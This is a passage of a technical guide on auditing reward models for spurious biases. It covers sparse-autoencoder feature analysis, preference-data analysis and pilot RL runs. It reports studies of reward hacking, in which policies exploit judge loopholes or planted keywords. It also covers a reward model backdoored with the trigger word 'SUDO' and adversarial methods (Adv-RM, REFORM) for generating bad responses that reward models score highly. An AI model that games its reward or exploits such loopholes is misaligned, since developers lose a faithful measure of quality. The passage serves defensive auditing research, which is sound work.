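Shi and colleagues tested their 32 features by using them to choose training pairs. They ranked the pairs by how much more the safety features favored the chosen response, swapped the labels on the top 5%, and trained a new reward model. The table shows the results for the 1-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2:

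| Pairs with swapped labels | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| Random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| Chosen by reward gap | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| Chosen by SAE features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

The features clearly pick out pairs that matter for learning about safety. But the test doesn't show that the original reward model's scores depend on those features, because the damage comes from training a new model on wrong labels. Ablating the features in the original model would test this dependence directly. Using the ranking to remove the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% after removing the same number at random.

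### Removing formatting features

Sun and colleagues edit the reward model being inspected, using a method called SteerRM. They start with 500 markdown responses and plain-text copies of them, which GPT-4.1 mini wrote with instructions to keep the wording the same. For each SAE feature, they calculate the average difference in activation between the two versions and divide it by a measure of how much that difference varies. The ten features with the highest ratios respond most strongly and consistently to markdown, and SteerRM sets them to zero whenever the reward model scores a response.

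They tested six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, using public SAEs trained on the base language model, so they didn't have to train any SAEs themselves. The test was *RM-Bench*, which compares correct and incorrect responses in different styles. The table averages accuracy over the six models:

| Version | Correct response more elaborate (easy) | Same style (normal) | Incorrect response more elaborate (hard) |
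|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten SAE features removed | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Average activation difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Removing the ten features raised hard accuracy by 7.3 points and lowered easy accuracy by 5.1. Some loss on the easy comparisons is expected, because the reward model can rely less on formatting to get them right. The gap between easy and hard accuracy, which measures style bias, fell from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 70% remained. Some of the remaining gap may be due to length, which *RM-Bench* also varies.

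The last row shows a simpler edit, which subtracts the average difference between markdown and plain activations at each layer. Sun and colleagues conclude from its poor results that effective debiasing requires an SAE, but the comparison is too narrow to support that. The simpler edit subtracts the same full vector from every response, even one with no formatting. For two of the six models, it overcorrected so much that hard accuracy reached about 81% while easy accuracy fell to about 20%. The null-space projection that Fein and colleagues used would have been a fairer comparison because it removes only as much of a direction as each activation contains.

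When SteerRM edits a reward model, it replaces each activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. Reconstructing a layer changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14, depending on the layer, even when no features were removed. The accuracy table compares the edited models with the originals, so some of the change may come from the reconstruction rather than the removal of features. An auditor can avoid this by subtracting only the unwanted features' contribution from the original activation, or can measure it by running the model with reconstruction alone.

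Most of the 100 features that responded best to formatting were in layers 1 to 3, which fits the idea that early layers detect surface details such as asterisks. However, the search covered only layers 0 to 9 of the 32, because SAEs trained on the base model reconstructed the reward models' later activations badly. Later layers may therefore also have formatting features.

Edits based on one reward model's features can also work poorly on another. Editing the Tulu 3 reward model using the ten features from the Skywork model raised its hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered its easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2% and its overall accuracy by 6.5 points. The two models share a base model, and markdown activates similar features in both, but they evidently use those features differently when calculating the reward.

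The public descriptions of these features are unreliable too. One feature that responds to markdown's bold markers has the description "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". Another that responds to bold and italic markers has a description about data structures in Python. A language model wrote both descriptions after reading passages in which the features were active, and it described the topic of the passages instead of the markers. A search of the descriptions for "bold" would miss both features, although the pattern is obvious in the passages.

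### Detecting edits that reverse a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) makes the best case for SAE features over ordinary activations. It studies small edits that make a reward model prefer the worse of two responses. In one kind, GPT-4o rephrases the words that most affect the reward for up to 15 rounds, stopping if the preference reverses. In another, the better response gets a warning that it may be harmful, and the worse one gets a sentence calling it helpful and safe. Among HH pairs that Skywork-V2-8B had ranked correctly, rephrasing reversed the preference in 41% and the added sentences did so in 36%.

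The researchers trained a small neural network to distinguish edited pairs from unedited ones. It received the absolute difference between the two responses' activations, either in their original form or as SAE features. The table shows its accuracy for Skywork-V2-8B, where guessing gives about 50%:

| Edit | Original activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing by GPT-4o | 50.9% | 94.6% |
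| Rephrasing by Claude, not used in training | 53.5% | 72.5% |
| Added sentences | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| Added sentences with new wording | 54.9% | 83.1% |

On another reward model, a linear probe did no better than the network at detecting rephrasing from the original activations. SAE features therefore have a large advantage on this task. But the task is to distinguish edited pairs from unedited ones, so a detector could succeed by learning GPT-4o's writing style. The lower accuracy on Claude's rephrasing suggests that this happened to some extent. Including rephrased pairs whose ranking stayed the same would show whether the detector recognizes the reversal itself. The comparison may also understate how well the original activations work, because the network receives only the difference between the two responses' activations, which removes any change that rephrasing makes equally to both.

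The researchers then tried to correct the reversed pairs by suppressing the 200 features whose activation the edits had increased most. They ran an important control on a reward model with a planted backdoor, meaning that the word "SUDO" in the prompt reverses its preferences. They suppressed 200 random features as well:

| Edit | Corrected with selected features | Corrected with random features |
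|---|---|---|
| Backdoor word | 95.1% | 14.1% |
| Added sentences | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Rephrasing | 35.4% | 34.8% |

Every pair in this test starts in the wrong order, so anything that disturbs the scores will correct some pairs. For rephrasing, ablating the selected features did no better than ablating random ones. Without this random control, a correction rate of 35% would have looked like partial success. The same control would be useful in any study that reports an improvement from ablating features.

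Suppressing features also reduced a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%. A second method leaves the activations unchanged and adds to the reward a learned correction calculated from the SAE features. It kept accuracy near its original level and corrected most pairs with added sentences, but it did less well on rephrasing in HH. Like the sycophancy penalty that Papadatos and Freedman added, the correction can work whether or not the original reward depended on those features.

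### Building a reward model from sparse features

An alternative is to design a reward model whose score comes directly from SAE features. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call their version SARM. They train an SAE on the middle layer of a language model, discard all the later layers, and calculate the reward as a weighted sum of the features at the last token:

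$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Training on preference pairs then updates the weights $w_i$ and the remaining layers but keeps the SAE's encoder fixed. The reward difference between two versions of a response is exactly $\sum_i w_i(z_i^1 - z_i^0)$, so an auditor can divide a bias strength of 0.5 among the features responsible for it without attribution patching or ablation.

Using SARM doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. A SARM model with about 4 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an older Skywork model with 7.5 billion. SARM scored 68.4 when a random encoder replaced its trained one.

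Interpreting an exact calculation still requires knowing what each feature means. GPT-4o described one positively weighted feature as ethical considerations. Its examples include a warning against asking for sensitive information by email and an offer to answer any other questions. If the feature responds to both, SARM may be rewarding a stock closing line through a feature labeled as ethics. Another positively weighted feature is supposedly about calculations and programming, but its examples include two sentences that announce a final answer in a box. In both cases, paired tests could distinguish the described meaning from the spurious one.

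Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, build a much smaller model. They count how often each SAE feature is active in chosen and rejected responses, then select the 128 features that most favor each side. They measure how far a response's activation extends along these 256 directions and train a small network to turn the measurements into a reward. The language model itself doesn't change. The table shows the accuracy of the result, along with three alternatives, on pairs about safety, resistance to harmful prompts, and truthfulness:

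| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected SAE directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| SAE feature strengths | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Whole activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The selected directions beat 256 random ones by only 1.4 to 2.9 points. The random directions therefore contain most of the same information, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the selected features are the reasons people prefer one response to another. However, policies trained on data filtered by the selected-direction reward models scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than those trained on data filtered by the whole-activation model.

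An auditor can't use SARM or SparseRM to find out what is wrong with an existing reward model. Either one would replace that model with a new one, which may have different biases and needs its own inspection.

### Preference data before there is a reward model

Developers can look for the source of a bias even earlier, in the preference data. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They train an SAE on the differences between the two embeddings in each pair, and then use logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects the annotators' choices. In simplified form, the model is

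$$P(y_A \succ y_B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \beta_j\, z_j\Big)$$

where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the difference between responses A and B. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward gap written as a weighted sum of features.

The method distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both responses in every pair use about the same amount of bold text, the labels can't show whether people like it. A reward model trained on them may still favor bold text, perhaps because of its pretraining. A list of the features that vary within pairs at least lets a developer see which features are missing from it, and the data give the reward model no guidance on those.

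Across seven datasets, *What's In My Human Feedback?* finds that a small number of interpretable features account for most of what can be predicted about the labels, few enough that a developer could read the list in an afternoon. On the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues also estimated separate weights for individual annotators on subjective features, which improved predictions. A coefficient averaged over all annotators can therefore hide disagreement about whether a feature is desirable.

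A large coefficient doesn't prove that annotators care about the feature itself. The feature may only accompany something they value, as length often accompanies thoroughness. The trained reward model may also weight the features differently. Christian, Thompson and colleagues found that reward models trained on identical data inherited different values from their base models. Features that look suspicious in the data are good candidates for paired tests once the reward model is ready.

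### When a feature tracks something else

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) show that the features that separate high from low rewards can easily be misinterpreted. They collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, ran them through Llama-3.1-8B, and trained an SAE on the activations. The rewards came from the reinforcement learning data, so the study examines how a language model represents rewarded text rather than a learned reward model.

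They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form distinct clusters and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features. It rose to 0.79 when they kept only the features that best separated the groups and mapped them to fewer dimensions. Someone could have mistaken this result for the discovery of features for good reasoning.

The researchers then checked whether the text alone could explain the separation. The table gives the AUC for telling high-reward from low-reward solutions, where 0.5 is guessing:

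| Information available to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases | 0.84 |
| Words and phrases, without digits or answer formatting | 0.83 |
| Length, finished reasoning section, boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

Among the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed final answer and all finished their reasoning section, compared with 69% and 83% of the low-reward ones. The features could therefore be separating complete solutions from incomplete ones. The figure for the three structural cues is uncertain (reported spread ±0.20), but the word-based classifier is stronger evidence for the same point, and it needs neither an SAE nor access to a model's activations.

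A public SAE trained on ordinary text didn't separate the groups (silhouette score about 0.01). Nagilla and colleagues conclude that much of the 0.79 score came from training the SAE, selecting features and measuring the separation on the same examples. An auditor should select features on one set of responses and test them on another.

Completeness is a reasonable thing to reward, since an unfinished solution is usually less useful. But it would be a mistake to label the feature "reasoning" and conclude that the reward favors better arguments. An auditor could test whether it does by giving the reward model sound and unsound solutions that both end with a boxed answer.

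### Whether SAEs find more than cheaper methods

None of these studies tests whether an SAE finds unknown biases that a cheaper method would miss. Several include simpler alternatives, but on other tasks:

| Study | Simpler alternative | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Subtracting an average activation difference | Reducing a known formatting bias |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Probes and classifiers on ordinary activations | Detecting known kinds of edits |
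| Shi and colleagues | Random choice and reward gaps | Choosing training pairs to relabel or remove |
| Liu, Li and colleagues | Random directions and whole activations | Predicting preferences |
| Nagilla and colleagues | Classifiers that read the text | Separating high-reward from low-reward solutions |

The objection to Riggs and Brinkmann's study therefore still applies. Having a language model read scored responses and suggest patterns, as Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy do in their black-box search, essentially automates the reader's proposal. This method needs no access to the weights, and it has already found odd biases such as the preference for triple spaces.

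A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run, because that search and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* both used Skywork-V2-8B. Researchers could give two teams the same responses and computing budget, one to use an SAE method and the other a black-box search, without telling either team which biases earlier work had confirmed. Each team would submit a ranked list of suspected biases, and the researchers would run paired tests on new prompts to count how many were real. They could also plant a few unfamiliar biases in the reward model to see how many each method missed.

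The SAE method would have some disadvantages in such a comparison. It can only report features that are active in the responses it examines, so those responses would have to include triple spacing, as they did in the black-box search. The dictionary may also lack a separate feature for a rare pattern, or split a common one among several features. But an SAE responds to details that a language model reading for meaning might overlook, such as a particular punctuation mark after a particular phrase.

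Until someone runs that comparison, the black-box search is the better place to start. An SAE is most useful afterward, when an auditor has a surprising result from a paired test and wants to know what else the edit changed. For a reward model built on a language model with public SAEs, this check takes little more compute than running the edited pairs through the early layers.

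## Pilot runs that optimize against the reward model

The methods so far examine responses that exist before training on the reward, but training changes which responses the policy writes. Whether a feature spreads depends on the policy as well as the reward model. The policy has to produce the feature at least occasionally, and its responses with the feature have to outscore its other responses to the same prompt. A pilot run tests both conditions, which a paired test can't do because it compares only two versions of one response.

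### How quickly a feature spreads

To see how a feature's frequency starts to change, write the optimal policy from the first section in terms of $s = 1/\beta$, so that $s = 0$ gives the reference policy and a larger $s$ means stronger optimization:

$$\pi_s(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{s\,r(y)}}{Z(s)}$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

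$$\frac{d}{ds}\log \pi_s(y) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[r]$$

A response therefore gains probability as long as its reward is above the policy's current average. Now let $g(y)$ be 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of $g$ is the feature's frequency. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[g] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}\big[g\,(r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_s}(g, r)$$

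At $s = 0$ this is the covariance between the feature and the reward under the reference policy. Shapira and colleagues prove the same result in their analysis of sycophancy.

For a feature with base rate $p$, the covariance equals $p(1-p)\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the average reward of the reference policy's responses with the feature minus the average of those without it. Suppose 30% of responses have the feature and they score 0.2 higher on average. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.042. At $\beta = 0.5$, $s$ is 2, so the approximation gives a rise in frequency of 2 × 0.042 = 0.084, to about 38%. If the feature adds a constant 0.2 to the reward, the exact formula from the first section gives 39%. The approximation fails when optimization is strong. At $\beta = 0.05$, it gives 114%, while the exact answer is 96%.

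The gap $\Delta$ is not the bias strength from a paired test. Write the reward as $r = Bg + q$, where $B$ is the effect of the feature itself and $q$ is the reward for everything else in the response. Then

$$\Delta = B + \big(\mathbb{E}[q \mid g=1] - \mathbb{E}[q \mid g=0]\big)$$

A paired test estimates $B$. If the reward model subtracts 0.3 for the feature, but responses with it otherwise score 0.5 higher, $\Delta$ is again 0.2 and the share of responses with the feature again grows from 30% to about 38%.

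An auditor can estimate the covariance without training anything by scoring several responses to each prompt, marking which ones have the feature, and averaging the covariances within prompts. Shapira and colleagues tested how well this kind of measurement predicts the direction of change. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer, and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then ran best-of-n with responses from another model. Sycophancy increased with n on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and decreased on the others. This result would have been nearly guaranteed if both steps had used the same responses, but because they used different ones, it shows that the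 direction of the gap can carry over from one model to another.

### Passing the paired test and spreading anyway

The gap doesn't always carry over. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) gave a policy's good responses a meaningless habit by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on helpful, safe answers that kept mentioning "AI" and on unhelpful, harmful answers that didn't. The policy learned to give a mix of both kinds of answer mainly when the prompt contained "can you".

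They then ran a paired test on four public reward models that had no connection to this policy. GPT-4.1-mini wrote two similar responses to each of 1,000 prompts, one with frequent mentions of "AI" and one without. All four reward models scored the version without "AI" higher on average, so none of them has the bias. The table compares this result with the rewards the same models gave the policy's own responses during best-of-n sampling. Each gap is the average reward with "AI" minus the average without it.

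| Reward model | "AI" version wins the paired test | Gap in the paired test | Gap among the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-8B | 24.2% | −4.52 | +31.1 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 12.9% | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.36 | +1.02 |

With each of the four reward models, the share of selected responses that mentioned "AI" rose as n increased. The models were arguably scoring correctly, since the responses that mentioned "AI" were far better, but a developer would still end up with a policy that talks about AI constantly.

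The researchers also ran best-of-n on two ordinary fine-tuned models, with SARM as the reward model. As n rose from 4 to 16, the share of responses mentioning "AI" fell from 15.6% to 13.4% for one model and from 17.6% to 14.8% for the other. Selecting responses with SARM increased mentions of "AI" in one policy and slightly reduced them in two others. An auditor should run pilots on a policy as close as possible to the planned one, ideally from the same model family and with the same fine-tuning data.

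Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained the link between "AI" and quality, and the bad responses even ordered the user to do harmful things. They say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces such links. In a milder version, the responses with "AI" were only slightly better, and they trained a reward model on preferences between that policy's responses. Best-of-16 still raised the share of responses with "AI" from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds of response were about equally good, the share didn't rise. A weak link seems quite possible in practice, for example if a policy learned from a teacher model whose most careful answers all begin with the same phrase.

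### Best-of-n sampling

The least compute-intensive pilot is best-of-n sampling from the reference policy, which involves no training. The auditor compares the selected responses with randomly chosen ones. Scoring 64 responses to each of 500 prompts takes 32,000 runs of the reward model, and subsets of the same samples give the results for smaller n.

Shapira and colleagues derive a covariance formula for this case too. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than $y$. The feature's frequency changes by

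$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\, U^{\,n-1}\big)$$

Selection depends only on how the responses rank, so the reward's scale has no effect, and a top response that leads by 0.01 is selected just as one that leads by 10 is. When n is large, $U^{n-1}$ is close to zero for all but the top-ranked responses. Suppose a feature appears in half of the top-scoring tenth of responses and in 5% of the rest, or 9.5% overall. With n = 16, the selected response has a $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%, chance of coming from the top tenth. If the feature is unrelated to rank within each group, its share among selected responses rises to about 42%.

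To judge how hard this pilot has pushed, the auditor can use an upper limit on the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the reference policy:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | Upper limit on the KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. For a model with two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when each possible response is so unlikely that the n samples almost never include a repeat, which is generally true of paragraph-length answers but not of one-word answers.

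Going from 64 to 1,024 samples takes 16 times as much compute and raises the limit on distance from the reference policy by less than 3 nats. If an earlier run with the planned recipe ended 20 nats from its reference policy, a best-of-64 pilot would cover only the early part of that distance. Best-of-n also can't select what the reference policy doesn't write. A feature with a base rate of 0.16% appears at least once among 16 samples only 2.5% of the time, so best-of-16 can't raise its share above 2.5%. With 64 samples, the maximum is about 10%. Training can raise the share further because each update makes the feature more common in the next batch of samples.

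### A short run on a small policy

The second kind of pilot is a smaller version of an ordinary reinforcement learning run. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give a good example of how to set one up, although they used language model judges as the reward instead of scalar reward models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on math problems for 300 steps of GRPO, which took 4.8 hours on average on a single GPU. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each of 14 kinds of empty or formulaic answer and how often the judge accepted each kind. During training, they monitored the policy's output with pattern detectors and a rule-based answer checker, neither of which contributed to the reward.

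Every ten steps, the policy answered each of 100 held-out problems twice. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited if the share of answers that followed it, were wrong, and were accepted by the judge was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive checks. Requiring two checks guards against random jumps, and measuring from the starting level avoids counting errors the judge made from the beginning as effects of training.

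For a scalar reward model, a useful log contains:

- the average reward, and its spread among responses to the same prompt;
- the KL divergence from the reference policy;
- an independent evaluator's score on prompts outside the training set;
- the frequency of every suspected feature and its covariance with the reward within prompts;
- the full text of the responses to a fixed set of prompts, saved every ten steps or so;
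- the random seed, $\beta$, and any rescaling of the reward.

The saved text is the most important item because it lets the auditor later count a feature that nobody suspected when the run began.

A pilot run may show no change because the policy learned nothing. If the average reward never rose, the pilot hasn't tested the reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises checking that the policy sometimes succeeds and that rewards vary within each group of responses. If they don't vary, the policy can't learn, and the run looks the same as one that is starting slowly. Scalar reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, but a pilot that uses one can still fail to raise the average reward.

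The results of Lyu and colleagues also support the idea that a policy exploits a feature only if the feature is rewarded and the policy produces it often enough. They fine-tuned the starting policies to produce the patterns at different rates. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy exploited at least one pattern, and the first one it exploited always had the highest base rate multiplied by the judge's acceptance rate. The acceptance rate alone picked the right pattern in 6 of the 12 runs, and the base rate alone in 2. One run paired a policy without this fine-tuning with the type of judge that had been most exploitable in earlier work. That policy produced the patterns 5 times in 76,800 responses and never exploited any.

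A pilot should continue past the first exploit, because in several runs a second pattern that the judge accepted more often replaced the first, in one case 130 steps later. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained some policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, to see what over-optimization produced. Training this long is a sensible default for a pilot, which doesn't have to yield a usable policy.

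### Choosing the independent evaluator

The evaluator checks whether responses actually improve as the reward rises. For questions with definite answers, a rule-based checker is the best choice. Lyu and colleagues' checker agreed with a blind manual check on 195 of 200 responses, and the other five were correct answers in the wrong format. Open-ended requests need people or a language model judge, preferably one unconnected to the reward model or its training labels.

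Hahm and colleagues vetted their judge, GPT-4.1, in three ways. In a paired test for the feature under study, it chose the version without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Its rankings correlated moderately with those of two models from other companies (0.48 and 0.51). Finally, for about 1,000 prompts, 20 people picked the best and worst of four responses, and GPT-4.1 ranked their best choice above their worst 75% of the time.

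A spurious feature can spread during a pilot even while the score from a well-vetted evaluator rises. When Hahm and colleagues optimized their policy with PPO against a reward model trained on the policy's own responses, the share of responses mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. The win rate judged by GPT-4.1 also rose, because the responses were becoming more helpful and less harmful. A falling evaluator score is a strong sign of reward hacking, but the auditor still has to count features separately.

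### Planted words for under a dollar

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows that such runs can be cheap, reporting one that cost $0.64 and took 30 minutes. The company, which sells computing for AI training, trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps with a reward for using a particular word that the prompt never mentioned. The reward was a keyword check rather than a learned reward model, so the rewarded feature was known.

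In the first experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest. Each run rewarded a different word:

| Rewarded word | Base rate | Steps until half of the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

"Copper" took 45 steps, and "forgotten" took 11. If training had multiplied the odds of both words by the same factor at every step, "copper" would have taken about 26. It probably took longer because a policy can't learn from a word it hasn't written. With a batch size of 128, "forgotten" would at first appear ten times in each batch, "copper" about once every two or three batches, and "Tuesday" about once every five.

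Prime Intellect concludes that no feature is too rare to be exploited, but its experiment supports this only down to the lowest rate it tried. "Tuesday" was about 25 times as common as the exploitable patterns in Lyu and colleagues' run without special fine-tuning, where no exploitation emerged in 300 steps. In a run of limited length, some features will be too rare to matter. The lowest rates are also uncertain. All six rates match whole-number counts out of 640, so the three rarest words may have appeared in only one, two and three sample stories. The table reports a single run per word, and *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the initial rate of hacking doesn't by itself determine when hacking takes over.

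In this experiment, the difficulty of the legitimate task made a large difference. The model wrote short texts that had to meet formal requirements, such as having exactly five sentences and no commas. The reward combined a score for meeting these requirements with a hidden bonus for using the word "silver".

| How the requirements counted | Score for the requirements | Steps until half of the texts had "silver" |
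|---|---|---|
| All had to be met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest counted | Perfect from the start | 47 |
| Meeting any one was enough | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average over all of them | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven of them | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

When every response gets the same score for the requirements, only the hidden word, "silver", makes a difference to the reward, so the model learns only to use that word. This happens whether the task is impossible or trivial. The word spread more slowly when the model could still earn reward by improving at the task. Adding a rule against the letter "v" made "silver" spread more easily, even though the word contains a "v", because the rule was so hard to follow that progress on the task stalled.

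Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems. This is compatible with Prime Intellect's result because the two rewards work differently. Prime Intellect's bonus was added to the task score, so it still mattered when that score was perfect. In the math experiment, an empty answer could at best earn the same reward as a correct one. On easy problems the policy already earned that reward most of the time, and GRPO gives little credit for a success that most of the group shares. On hard problems, each accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much credit. Most biases in scalar reward models resemble the bonus, since bold text or flattery raises the score of good and bad answers alike. A pilot on prompts that are much easier or harder than the planned ones could therefore give a misleading estimate of how fast such a bias spreads.

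In every run where "silver" took over, the variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of the word reaching half of the responses. This is largely arithmetic, because a yes-or-no feature present in a fraction $p$ of responses has variance $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50%. The feature is therefore already widespread when the variance peaks. An alarm set at half the maximum variance would go off earlier, when the feature is in about 15% of responses.

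Telling the 1B model not to write about metals unexpectedly made "silver" take off earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64. In a 3B model, it took off at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it. The researchers suggest that mentioning metals at all may have made the word more likely. So few runs provide only weak evidence, but the result is a reason to use the planned system prompt in a pilot rather than one that warns against the suspected feature.

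### Training a policy to find bad responses

The pilot that takes the most compute trains a policy to find bad responses that the reward model scores highly, instead of imitating the planned run. In Bukharin and colleagues' version, Adv-RM, a second reward model stands in for quality. The policy earns reward for responses that the second model scores as low as possible, provided the reward model being tested scores them above its average for ordinary responses. A filter then keeps only the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.

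The table shows how often the target reward model preferred the adversarial response to an ordinary one while the judge preferred the ordinary one. The last column gives the result for policies that were only over-optimized against the target.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Over-optimized, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
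| Llama-Nemotron-70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Each reward model had a different weakness. Skywork-Gemma gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-340B to responses without punctuation. The second row also gives reason for caution about using language models as evaluators, because Llama 405B confirmed far fewer of the failures than people did. Part of the difference may be because a language model's verdict counted only if it chose the same response in both orders.

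The over-optimized policies often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The researchers treat this as a failure to attack the reward model. For an auditor, it may be the more relevant finding, since the planned run will also optimize the reward without a second model that favors low-quality responses. A short ordinary run gives a better idea of what training is likely to produce than Adv-RM, which shows what a reward model could be made to accept.

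Adv-RM also can't find flaws that the two reward models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. A shared preference for bold text, for example, would produce no disagreement between their scores. Training one adversarial policy took as much compute as an ordinary policy training run in that study, about 12 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, so the method makes most sense when the planned policy is much larger or when the developers intend to reuse the responses as training data. Adding about 1,000 of these responses as rejected examples, in two rounds, produced a reward model on which the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with this reward model kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary reward model.

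REFORM, introduced by Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, takes less compute than a pilot run and uses no reinforcement learning. It steers a language model while the model writes. To find bad responses with high rewards, it starts with a model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad answers. At each token, the reward model scores the most likely continuations, and the program picks one that combines a high reward with fluent text. To find good responses with low rewards, it starts with a well-behaved model and steers it toward low rewards.

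REFORM found more good responses with low rewards than random edits or prompting a language model with a list of attributes did. It only roughly matched those simpler methods at finding bad responses with high rewards, which matter more for reward hacking. One possible weakness is that REFORM scores unfinished responses with a reward model trained on finished ones. Adding the failures it found to the training data made the reward model more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs by 0.6 to 1.7 points. In the version published in 2026, Pathmanathan and Huang report an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45%.

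### Reading the result

After a pilot, the auditor samples responses to the same held-out prompts from the policy before and after optimization, using the same sampling settings. Simple counts of length, formatting and individual words will reveal some differences. To find others, the auditor can have a language model read unlabeled batches from before and after and suggest what distinguishes them, much as in the automated search. The auditor then counts how often each suggested feature appears in fresh samples. If a feature appears in 10 of 500 responses before optimization and 30 of 500 after, with one response per prompt, the increase is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 6.4.

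A feature can become more common during a pilot run even if the reward model doesn't favor it. When Prime Intellect rewarded only the word "Tuesday", nine other tracked words shifted by more than five points. "Iron" rose by 20 points, "seven" by 12 and "river" by 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The model had apparently switched from fairy tales to adventure stories, in which a day of the week fits better. Rewarding "copper" had almost no such side effects, since copper keys and copper-colored leaves already suit a forest story. Someone who saw only the stories from the "Tuesday" run might have wrongly concluded that the reward favored "iron".

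Paired tests on the features that grew can separate these cases:

| Frequency in the pilot | Effect on reward in a paired test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Positive | The reward model favors the feature |
| Rose | Zero or negative | The feature accompanies something else the reward model favors |
| Didn't rise | Positive | The policy rarely writes it, or it accompanies something the reward model penalizes |

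In the first case, the auditor should repair the reward model if the feature is spurious by the standard set at the start. In the second case, as with "AI" and "iron", the reward model has no preference for the feature to remove. The auditor has to find out what the feature accompanies, and the fix may be to change the policy's fine-tuning data. In the third case, the feature is still a risk if the full run will be longer than the pilot or will start from a policy that writes the feature more often.

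A second pilot with a different random seed shows which changes repeat. A third, with an unrelated reward model, shows which changes occur under almost any reward. If responses get longer in all three, the cause may be the training algorithm or the prompts.

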